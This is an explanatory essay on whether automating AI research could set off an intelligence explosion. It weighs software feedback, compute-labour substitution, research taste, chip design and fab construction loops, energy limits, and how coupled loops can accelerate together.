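In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Ord says that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but that an explosion is still credible. He doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, but he doesn't consider finite growth safe. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress at the human pace would happen every year.

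The difference between singular and finite growth matters even less if software has a ceiling. Forethought guessed that software could improve a trillionfold, or 40 doublings, before reaching it. The company with six-month cycles and growing gains would reach that ceiling in its ninth cycle, within four and a half years. The company with halving cycles would reach it within one year. The minimum cycle length therefore delays the same result by a few years, though that delay could matter a great deal to anyone preparing for it.

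The last stretch to superintelligence can be fast even if each improvement cycle has a fixed delay. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, simulates a cycle in which better AI takes half a year to raise research productivity. This delay limits how fast a small gain can amplify itself, however much computing power or staff the company adds. But with very strong feedback, the simulated AI goes from human-level to superintelligent in 0.45 years, less than one cycle, compared with 72 years without feedback. AI can improve enormously within one cycle if earlier cycles have already made research productive enough. Burtsev chose this feedback strength to illustrate a rapid transition and has no direct measurement to support it. With two weaker settings, the transition takes 2.7 and 11.8 years.

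Some improvements also require no new training run. Forethought lists better prompts, better use of tools, more efficient ways to run a finished model, and perhaps fine-tuning. It considers an explosion that finishes in under ten months unlikely, unless such improvements turn out to be large or training runs have already become shorter. The proof by Li and colleagues doesn't cover a loop that also includes improvements that take effect instantly.

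Ord doubts that quick changes to an AI system can go far on their own. An AI can redesign its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. That seems likely for prompts and tools, but less certain for fine-tuning, which changes the model itself. Even gains that soon run out could speed up progress, because they would let a company get more research out of each model while it trains the next.

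## Whether computing power, data or human judgement would hold the loop back

The Jones equation includes a term for research labour but none for experiments. It therefore implies that a company that suddenly had a million AI researchers would improve its software very fast, however many chips it had. But researchers learn whether an idea works by running it, and every run takes compute. A million researchers sharing the chips that a few thousand people used before might spend most of their time waiting for results.

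Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds a second step to this objection. AI could speed up progress for a while by using the chips more efficiently. But as ideas get harder to find, each new one takes more experiments. Once the experiments use as little computing power as possible, progress on a fixed number of chips slows down.

### How far thought can replace experiments

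The strength of the objection depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, and a company responds by using 2 per cent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Either input can largely replace the other when the elasticity is above 1, but below 1 they work more like taxis and drivers, where extra drivers soon achieve nothing without more taxis.

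Economists usually put this into a formula, here with equal weights on the two inputs:

research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The exponent ρ (rho) is 1 − 1/elasticity. Suppose labour and compute both start at 1, then labour rises a thousandfold while compute stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1 ÷ (½ + ½ ÷ 1,000), or just under 2. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½ and output is (½ + ½ × √1,000)², or about 266.

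| Elasticity | Output if labour rises 100-fold | 1,000-fold | 100,000-fold | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | 266 | About 25,000 | No ceiling |

Forethought reports that economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and physical capital in the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap the speed-up at anywhere from 2 to 100 times. Epoch AI used 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would stall before efficiency had risen tenfold.

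The ceiling also depends on the assumption of equal weights. The weight on compute corresponds to its share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill guess in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* that this share is about two thirds, which would lower the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.83 from 32 to about 8.

The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration also moves. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive three cases:

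- If the elasticity is above 1, the condition from the Jones equation stands, and *r* has to exceed 1.
- If it is exactly 1, *r* times labour's share of research spending has to exceed 1. With a labour share of one third, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other estimates also end up below the threshold.
- If it is below 1, software can accelerate on fixed compute only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

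### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity using the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and compute for 27 company-years, and examined how much compute per researcher rose as compute became cheaper relative to researchers.

The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers was 2.58, which would mean that extra researchers could easily make up for limited compute, removing the bottleneck. But a fixed amount of compute may support less research as models grow, if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counts near-frontier experiments, meaning research compute divided by the compute of the training runs themselves. The price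 of one such experiment rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

The second result is weaker than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption, even though the second version is meant to test whether their scarcity matters. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot. The one-third ratio is also in doubt for 2024 itself, because Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI that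 year implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs.

The first result is not robust either. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowered it to 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently lowered it to 0.89, which is below the threshold. Even at 0.89, research could speed up more than 300-fold with equal weights, so falling slightly below the threshold matters less than the three cases suggest.

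Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. The data are poor, and nobody knows whether research needs more experimental compute as training runs grow, which is where the two versions differ. The group suggests that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

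### Cheaper experiments

More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so the software loop increases the supply of both experiments and researchers. A sceptic could object that the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same, because frontier models become more capable too.

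Forethought has a good answer to the strictest form of that reply. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If research could not proceed without them, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it doesn't appear to have. This is evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against 0.7, because AI companies also hired many more researchers over those years, who could have partly made up for the shortage.

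Researchers can also learn from small experiments. If they can predict how a method will perform at full size from a test that uses a thousandth of the compute, they can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind speeds up research but does not change the conditions for an explosion. The bottleneck would ease as the loop runs only if AI kept getting better at predicting from small tests.

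Forethought also argues that elasticities from manufacturing are a poor guide. Most of them describe what happens within about a year, and studies over longer periods find higher values. Charles Jones has suggested that companies eventually invent methods that suit the inputs they have, and Forethought thinks fast AI researchers might do this in days or weeks. Measured ratios of labour to capital have also typically varied only about twofold, while an explosion would change the ratio by factors of thousands. But that gap makes a low ceiling as hard to rule out as a high one.

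Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, partly because its author finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible after talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour. In that range, fixed compute would hardly delay the start of an explosion but could cut it short. In the table, the two ends of the range differ by less than a factor of two when labour has risen 100-fold, and by a factor of about 16 when it has risen 100,000-fold. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute (chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

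If the elasticity is well below that range, abundant AI labour would speed up research once, and research output would then grow roughly in line with experiment compute. When any further acceleration occurred would depend on the supply of chips, which Epoch AI estimates is growing about 3.3-fold a year.

### Research taste

Researchers with good judgement need less compute because they run fewer unhelpful experiments. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. The economic estimates of substitution cover only the number of workers, so they leave out this effect. If AI's judgement improves beyond the human range, the same chips could yield far more progress than the table suggests.

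Until AI has that taste, people remain the scarce input, as they do in Tadepalli's model when AI can do only some research tasks. Evidence on AI's taste is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. They also cite a study in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly. In another study they cite, AI attempted four research projects on its own and showed weaknesses in both taste and execution.

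A METR experiment suggests that more copies of an AI cannot make up for this. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 in labour for each 1 per cent gain, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, but they fit two METR researchers' comparison of the agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the low branches and can't reach the higher ones.

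A lack of taste would therefore delay the start of an intelligence explosion. It would do less to stop one later, because once one model had enough taste, every copy of it would too.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Companies made the efficiency gains behind the estimates of *r* while their training runs were growing fast. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these gains depended on that growth. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

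The team first removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of them had cut the compute needed by less than half. Together with the Transformer design, they made the small model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Including other researchers' estimates for methods the team didn't test brings the total to about 76 times, far below 22,000.

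Most of the missing gains appear only in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage widened as the models grew. The total gain reaches a factor of 3,360 when extrapolated to the compute of leading models in 2023. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and they warn that the exact multipliers could be sensitive to how well LSTMs scale.

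This could seriously limit a company with a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case in which capability is compute times algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency above the level of compute adds nothing. If compute is 100 and efficiency is 50, capability is 5,000. AI can raise capability to 10,000 by doubling efficiency, but better algorithms then don't help until the company gets more chips, so an explosion would begin on time and then stop.

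Past rates of progress would also be misleading. A technique called mixture of experts roughly halves the compute a Transformer needs at any size. If a company kept training larger models with this technique and discovered nothing else, its algorithms would appear to improve by 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all after the first year compared with ordinary Transformers. Any *r* that includes such gains is too high for a company whose compute has stopped growing.

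Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because growing compute made them worth looking for. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed number of chips would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as some university laboratories already do. This is plausible, but the rate of such progress is unknown, and the historical estimates of *r* don't measure it.

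The need for large experiments could also hold back discovery, because a method that will matter greatly in a large model can look unremarkable in a small one. Josephson's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* (2025) found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the article objected that researchers originally found three of those advances, including the Transformer and mixture of experts, in runs about ten million times smaller than today's largest. Gundlach and colleagues' work partly supports this objection, since their tiny models were enough to show that the Transformer's lead grows with size. But they already knew which design had won, whereas an AI would have to choose among thousands of untested ideas without that knowledge.

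### Data

Some of what researchers count as algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of it does. If he is right, the loop needs good data that better code alone may not supply, and Ho and Whitfill say such a finding could lower their estimate of the chance of a software explosion. The size of the effect is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues discuss a large comparison in which the best dataset reportedly gave a tenfold efficiency gain, but most of the older web datasets tested were within a factor of three of one another.

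Cunningham and colleagues distinguish two sources of better data. Filtering the text for the main training run seems to give a one-time boost. The data for later training could keep growing. It includes practice tasks that an AI attempts and is graded on, and AI could help design those tasks. Such synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics.

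A data shortage is therefore more likely to delay gains in broad capabilities than to delay an explosion in the narrow ones that drive the loop. Feedback on skills such as negotiating or running a business is slow and ambiguous, and an AI may have to wait for real negotiations and businesses to produce it.

### Growth spurts

In the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe, progress races ahead until the part of the software that AI can't improve holds it back. If the compute costs of two necessary processes add up, then

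1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂,

where *A* is overall efficiency and AI improves only *A*₂.

Suppose training a model uses 100 units of compute, of which 90 go to the process that AI can improve. AI doubles that process's efficiency in the first year, and each later doubling takes 30 per cent less time than the one before.

| Doublings of the process that AI improves | Months since the start | Compute to train the same model | Overall efficiency growth per month during the latest doubling |
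|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 55 | 5.1 per cent |
| 2 | 20 | 32.5 | 6.5 per cent |
| 4 | 30 | 15.6 | 7.8 per cent |
| 5 | 33 | 12.8 | 7.1 per cent |
| 7 | 37 | 10.7 | 4.6 per cent |

Overall progress speeds up for two and a half years, and a forecaster could easily mistake this for the start of an explosion. By then the company has made most of the gain available to it. The cost can never fall below 10 units, even though AI is still improving its part of the software faster than ever. The example overstates how long the spurt would last, because slower overall progress would also slow the AI researchers' own improvement.

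A spurt can also end because the part that AI is improving has little room left to improve, though some algorithms have already improved by factors of thousands and may still get much better. When progress stalls, a company can assign its AI researchers to whatever is limiting it. If they can improve that too, a second spurt follows. If the remaining part depends on slow experiments or on judgement that the AI lacks, the explosion is delayed until there are more chips or a better model.

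## Feedback through chip design and chip factories

AI could also supply the extra chips. In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe two hardware feedback loops that could run alongside the software one.

In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print them). Existing factories then produce better chips, which run more and better AI researchers. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and operate more factories, and mine and transport the raw materials. The table gives Forethought's estimates for each loop. The last column excludes the effects of the other loops, regulation and other human obstacles.

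| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Time for one turn | Room before physical limits | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | Months | About a trillionfold | About 50 per cent |
| Chip technology | All research on computer hardware | Many months | About a millionfold | About 65 per cent |
| Chip production | All labour that builds and runs chip factories | Years | About 300,000-fold on Earth | About 80 per cent |

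Forethought expects later feedback loops to join earlier ones, which gives three kinds of intelligence explosion. A software explosion involves only the software loop. An AI-technology explosion adds the chip-technology loop, which raises the estimated chance of acceleration to 75 per cent. A full-stack explosion also adds the chip-production loop, which raises that chance to 90 per cent. Forethought's use of "intelligence explosion" here includes very fast progress that does not keep accelerating.

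The order in which software research, chip research and chip production are automated depends on how hard each is to automate. Much chip research relies on knowledge that specialists pass on to apprentices, so AI companies have little of it to train on. The work is also more varied than software research, and checking it often takes a physical experiment. Chip production will probably be automated last because it needs capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

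### From a new design to a working data centre

Suppose an AI finds a chip design that does twice as many operations with the same electricity. The AI would first test the design in a simulator. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026), which argues for automating this work, reports that AI agents cut the time to implement a design mechanism from months to minutes.

The company then sends the finished design to a factory, a step called tape-out. According to the same paper, a tape-out cycle takes 6 to 9 months on a 3-nanometre manufacturing process and 3 to 4 months on an older 12-nanometre one. The factory prints the chips on silicon discs called wafers, which go through thousands of steps.

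A few new chips make little difference to a company that already has many. Forethought estimates that making as many chips as already exist would take about 12 months, based on Nvidia's AI chip revenue, which has doubled about once a year. Data centres then have to install the chips, and the AI company needs about three months to train a new model on them.

The tape-out cycle on the newest process, the year of printing and the training run take 21 to 24 months in total, excluding design and installation. A company could shorten this by giving the first new chips to its AI researchers or its largest training run. It could also use an older process, on which an AI could try two designs in the time one takes on the newest. According to *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, specialised chips made at 12 nanometres can outperform general-purpose ones made at 7 nanometres by 2.5 times when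 running AI models. A company that already had specialised chips made at 3 nanometres would gain less from using an older process.

Improvements to the manufacturing process take longer. ASML has to build a new kind of machine, and a factory has to install it before it can print chips. Advances in basic materials science can take even longer to reach a finished chip. Forethought doesn't expect these delays to determine the speed of the whole loop. It thinks that chip design and machine research contribute more to progress, and that AI could shorten the delays as it improves.

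### Building another factory

A new factory must be built before it can repeat the later steps of the chip technology loop. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a LessWrong essay by a Samsung engineer who develops AI for a chip factory, gives typical durations for the stages involved, which partly overlap.

| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Build a leading-edge factory | 2 to 4 years |
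| Receive a lithography machine after ordering it | 12 to 18 months |
| Assemble the machine and set it up in the factory | 7 to 9 months |
| Let concrete reach full strength | About a month |
| Raise the share of working chips to a profitable level | 1 to 2 years |

Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the smallest features on a chip. Each machine costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons. One cycle of the feedback loop takes about three to six years if engineers start raising the share of working chips only after the factory is complete.

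AI could plan construction and analyse defects much faster than people. But finding the defects requires running real wafers, and some faults appear only at full production volume. The engineer therefore estimates that AI doing all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of leading-edge chip capacity from 14 per cent a year to only about 17 or 18 per cent. The engineer also thinks humanoid robots would add little, because leading-edge factories already run automatically except for maintenance and repair.

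The physical delays are more convincing than the growth estimate. The engineer calls that estimate a guess and wrote the essay with heavy use of Claude. The essay also gives ASML's output as about 65 machines a quarter in one passage and 65 a year in another. The estimate covers only the next two to three years, about as long as a factory takes to build, so it mostly shows how little AI could do before the feedback loop completes its first cycle.

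The engineer thinks that training programmes can fix the shortage of technicians. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, instead finds that a shortage of skilled people is the bottleneck, and that manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to supply more than 10^36 operations of cumulative compute by 2034. That would still be enough for ten million training runs of 10^29 operations, the size that Forethought suggests for an AI at the level of top human experts. If the paper is right, AI and robots that can do skilled work would remove the bottleneck, but if the engineer is right, chip production would still have to wait for machines and wafers.

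Robots could help more outside the chip factory, by making parts for lithography machines, constructing buildings and mining materials. 80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could be converted to make 100 million to a billion human-sized robots a year. Building a lithography machine takes much more skill than assembling a car, so the number of robots may matter less than their skill.

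### Returns to semiconductor research

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

The same data imply very high returns to research, which favors a feedback loop. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort doubled about four times while the number of transistors doubled more than 20 times. Each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of output, which makes *r* about 5. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β in the Jones equation is only 0.2 for semiconductors, compared with more than 3 for the American economy as a whole. Research effort rose so much because demand for better chips made it worth paying for.

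Suppose AI does all the research, extra researchers never duplicate each other's work, and the first doubling of chip performance takes two years. With β at 0.2, each doubling takes 43 per cent less time than the last. The next three take about 14, 8 and 4.5 months, and the formula gives infinite performance in less than five years. But the 4.5-month doubling would already be shorter than a tape-out cycle on a 3-nanometre process. If the historical return held, manufacturing delays would limit this loop well before a shortage of ideas did.

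There are several reasons to expect a lower return. The historical figure covers all research spending, including laboratories and equipment, while AI would directly supply only the thinking. If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and equipment is exactly 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition for software also applies here, and the loop accelerates only if thinking accounts for more than a fifth of research spending. If the elasticity is lower, a shortage of equipment could stop the acceleration.

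Progress has also slowed since the period Bloom and colleagues studied. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* cites an estimate that moving from 12 to 3 nanometres made chips at most 2.9 times as good for the models behind today's AI, whereas Moore's law predicted eight times. That is about one and a half doublings instead of three. Even if the slowdown halved the return, the return would still be well above 1, but it could keep falling as chips approach their limits. Forethought's estimate of 65 per cent seems reasonable, given the high historical return and much doubt about whether it will last.

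Chips already help to design better chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives this as an example of an older feedback loop, and *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth* points out that it has run for decades without explosive growth. This is good evidence that better tools alone are not enough to cause explosive growth. It is weaker evidence about AI that replaces the designers, because people still did much of the work during those decades, and better chips did not automatically increase the number of people.

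The estimate of β already includes the help designers got from better tools. For progress to accelerate without more people, each doubling of chip performance would have to raise research effort by about a seventh beyond that help. If AI did all the research, each doubling could double the effort, as long as the new chips replaced the old ones.

The case for acceleration in chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots with twice as many factories can build twice as many of both, which gives exponential growth. If the robots also improve their own technology even slightly, the growth rate rises. Scarce raw materials would slow growth, but Forethought argues that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity. 80,000 Hours cites Epoch AI models in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year. Output would then double about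 every two and a half years, which is very fast for an economy but slower than the recent growth of AI compute.

### How far hardware could improve

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) measures chip technology by the number of operations a chip performs with a joule of energy. Today's chips manage about 10^13. The physical ceiling comes from Landauer's limit, which says that one joule can erase at most 3 × 10^20 bits of information. If each operation erases about 10 bits, the most a chip could do is

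3 × 10^20 ÷ 10 = 3 × 10^19 operations per joule,

or about three million times as many as today. Reversible computing, which would avoid erasing information, could in principle go beyond this.

Only a small part of that gain is available with familiar technology. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that the current way of making chips allows a gain of about 200-fold. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that transistors will stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres. Chip research might therefore proceed quickly at first and then slow until somebody invents a different kind of computer.

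Forethought treats energy as the limit on chip production. In early 2025, AI chips used about 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. That share could perhaps rise 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold, for a combined increase of 300,000-fold. Capturing all of the sun's output in space would allow a further billion-fold increase. These are very rough estimates of what physics allows, and construction could stop far earlier. They matter for timing mainly because a loop that starts slowly would have a lot of room to speed up.

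### The hardware loops in 2025 and 2026

AI is already doing parts of chip design. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) describes benchmarks from 2023 to 2026 on which AI agents propose designs, repair errors, check the results and carry work from one design stage to the next. It finds that these agents have not been shown to deliver finished chips successfully or to produce a lasting gain in productivity. There is therefore little evidence yet that automating parts of the chip technology loop shortens the full cycle.

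The hardware supply is still growing quickly. 80,000 Hours reports that AI chip production doubles about every year. Total AI compute grows 3.3-fold a year, so better chips would account for the remaining factor of about 1.65. People and money drive most of this growth, so it is not evidence that either hardware loop is accelerating by itself.

AI chip production cannot double every year for long if leading-edge capacity grows by only 14 per cent a year. Chipmakers can make up the difference at first by giving AI chips a larger share of existing capacity. If AI chips started with a tenth of leading-edge capacity and their production doubled every year, they would need all of it after about four years. Production could then grow only as fast as companies built new factories.

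AI chips also need fast memory, which manufacturers make on separate production lines. If processor output doubles but memory output rises by 30 per cent, the number of complete AI systems can rise by only about 30 per cent, unless each uses less memory. AI that designs a better processor does not remove this limit unless it also improves memory or finds a way to do the same work with less memory.

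Cunningham and colleagues warn that electricity, capital and the growth of the wider economy could also become limits. Forethought's figures allow a rough estimate of when electricity might do so. If compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and chips become no more efficient, AI's electricity use rises 100-fold in less than four years, to between 10 and 30 per cent of the world's current supply. If chips instead achieve the full 200-fold efficiency gain possible with current technology, electricity use reaches that level after a little more than eight years, or around 2033. For compute to keep growing at that pace would then require a much larger electricity supply or a new kind of chip.

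Local power limits can slow expansion much earlier than global ones. A data centre needs a power plant or grid connection with enough capacity at its site, and finished chips can't contribute to AI research until they have power. The Samsung engineer cites an Epoch AI finding that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a hundredfold expansion would take about two years longer to arrange than a project at today's scale.

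### A later and more gradual explosion

If the software loop is too weak to accelerate alone, better chips could still strengthen it, and more factories could strengthen it further. Forethought describes three ways this could unfold:

- In a gradual scenario, the software and chip technology loops together are too weak. An explosion begins only once AI and robots also build factories, at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024, and becomes extremely fast later.
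- In a bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a short time and then slows down. Progress picks up again years later, when more and better chips arrive.
- In a rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in chipmaking so much that hardware takes over before software progress noticeably slows.

In the first two scenarios, superintelligence would arrive much longer after AI takes over AI research than it would in a software explosion. At present lead times, two turns of the chip technology loop take about four years, and two turns of the factory loop take at least six. The hardware loops can start before AI has taken over all of software research, so some of this time may pass before then. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* adds that AI will probably automate the tasks in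 each loop gradually, which would both delay the acceleration and spread it out.

Whether the factory loop would be fast enough to call an explosion depends on how much AI can shorten each turn. A 300,000-fold expansion is about 18 doublings. If every turn doubled production and took three years, the expansion would last more than 50 years. If AI eventually cut a turn to three months, 18 turns at that speed would take four and a half years. Nobody has shown that a chip factory can be built in three months, although Forethought notes that fruit flies can double their numbers, brains included, within days. A fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software, so this shows only that fast self-replication is physically possible.

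A hardware-driven explosion would be easier to see coming than a software-driven one. Companies order lithography machines and start building factories years before the chips exist, but a company can keep a better training algorithm secret until it has used it to train its next model.

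## How feedback loops that are weak alone can accelerate together

Forethought estimates the chance of acceleration at about 50 per cent for software alone and 90 per cent for all three loops. The estimate rises partly because two technologies whose progress would slow separately can accelerate together if each makes the other easier to improve.

### Two technologies that help each other

Call the technologies A and B. A could be AI software, for example, and B the chips that run it. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in either one raises its own pace of improvement by 0.6 per cent and the other's pace by 0.5 per cent:

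pace of A = *k* × A^0.6 × B^0.5

pace of B = *k* × B^0.6 × A^0.5

The constant *k* sets the overall speed. If B stays fixed, A's growth rate is proportional to A^0.6 ÷ A, or A^(−0.4), so it falls as A improves. B's growth rate likewise falls as B improves if A stays fixed. But if both start at the same level and improve together, B always equals A, and the pace of each is *k* × A^1.1. The growth rate of each is then proportional to A^0.1, so it rises as they improve.

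The table sets *k* so that the first doubling takes a year when both links work.

| Links that work | A improves a thousandfold | B improves a thousandfold | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A helps B, and B helps A | After 7.5 years | After 7.5 years | Both accelerate, and the formula reaches infinity after about 15 years |
| A helps B only | After 55 years | After 14 years | Both slow down |
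| Neither | After 55 years | After 55 years | Both slow down |

Removing one link is enough to end the acceleration. In the middle row, B still benefits from A, but B's progress does not speed up A. B's growth rate rises by about 2.5 per cent in the first ten months, while A is still improving quickly, and then falls permanently. Someone who measured only B during those months would see it accelerating, with no sign that the acceleration was temporary.

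### The dominant eigenvalue

The four elasticities form a grid of numbers, which mathematicians call a matrix.

| | Effect on the pace of A | Effect on the pace of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent improvement in A | 0.6 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 1 per cent improvement in B | 0.5 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

If both technologies improve by 1 per cent, the pace of each rises by 1.1 per cent. The multiplier, 1.1, is an eigenvalue of the matrix, meaning a factor by which a matrix multiplies a combination of changes when it leaves their proportions unchanged. The matrix's other eigenvalue is 0.1, which applies when A rises by 1 per cent and B falls by 1 per cent. The larger one, called the dominant eigenvalue, determines the long-run result because the technologies drift towards the proportions that go with it.

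Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, showed that a network of technologies accelerates by itself when the dominant eigenvalue of its matrix of elasticities is above 1. With a single technology, the matrix is one number, so this becomes the familiar condition that the elasticity is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues give a shortcut for checking whether two technologies accelerate together. Each technology's gap is the amount by which its elasticity to itself falls short of 1. If both gaps are positive, the pair accelerates when the product of the two cross-elasticities exceeds the product of the two gaps. In the example, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is more than 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The cross-elasticities don't have to be equal. With the same gaps, 0.2 in one direction and 1 in the other also pass, because their product is 0.2.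 But if either is zero, the product is zero and the pair fails the test.

Weak links matter most when one technology is already close to accelerating alone. If the software gap is only 0.05 and the hardware gap is 0.4, their product is 0.02, and links of 0.15 in each direction are enough for the two to accelerate together. Software may need little help from other sectors. A simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to trends in AI progress, reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and only 5 per cent of the research in other sectors. If improvement cycles have a minimum length, there is no singularity, but growth could still be very fast.

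The same arithmetic applies inside software. Cunningham and colleagues treat training efficiency and inference efficiency as two technologies. A better-trained AI finds ways to run models with less compute, and those savings make it possible to run more AI researchers to work on training. They think the second link, from inference efficiency to training efficiency, is weak at present, because METR's agents stopped finding ways to speed up NanoGPT's training after spending a few thousand dollars.

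### Money as a link

Revenue can connect technologies that have no direct effect on each other. A more capable AI earns its developer more money, the developer spends that money on chips and data, and these make the next AI more capable. Calculations for the software loop hold compute fixed, but in this loop compute grows with the AI's earnings.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this larger system. In words, it is

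software loop + spending on training + spending on research > 1.

Each term is a product of elasticities:

- The software loop is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability, times the effect of capability on the pace of algorithmic improvement, divided by the gap for algorithms.
- Spending on training is the effect of capability on revenue, times the combined effect of training compute and data on capability. This term needs no new algorithms, since a company can get a more capable AI by training with more chips and data.
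- Spending on research is the effect of capability on revenue, times the combined effect of experiment compute and inference compute on the pace of algorithmic improvement, times the effect of efficiency on capability, again divided by the gap for algorithms.

The condition assumes that 1 per cent more revenue makes the company add compute and data 1 per cent faster. It also assumes that the algorithms' effect on themselves and the second term are each at most 1, because either one above 1 would be enough for acceleration. If better AI brought in no extra revenue, the last two terms would be zero and only the software loop would remain.

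"Revenue" here can mean the income of one AI company or the output of the whole economy. A single company can usually buy more chips without raising their price much, but the whole industry cannot.

### How strong the investment loop is

Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the two spending terms. For software, they calculated that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has made engineers about 9 per cent more productive, against a threshold of 15 per cent. The software term is therefore about 0.6, and the two spending terms would have to add about 0.4 to bring the total to 1.

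If all of this comes from training compute, whose effect on capability is estimated at 6.5, each point must raise the company's budget by just over 6 per cent, or about 2.7-fold over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If engineers' real gains are closer to those in METR's survey, the software term is only about 0.2, and each point must raise the budget by about 13 per cent, or sevenfold over the 16 points.

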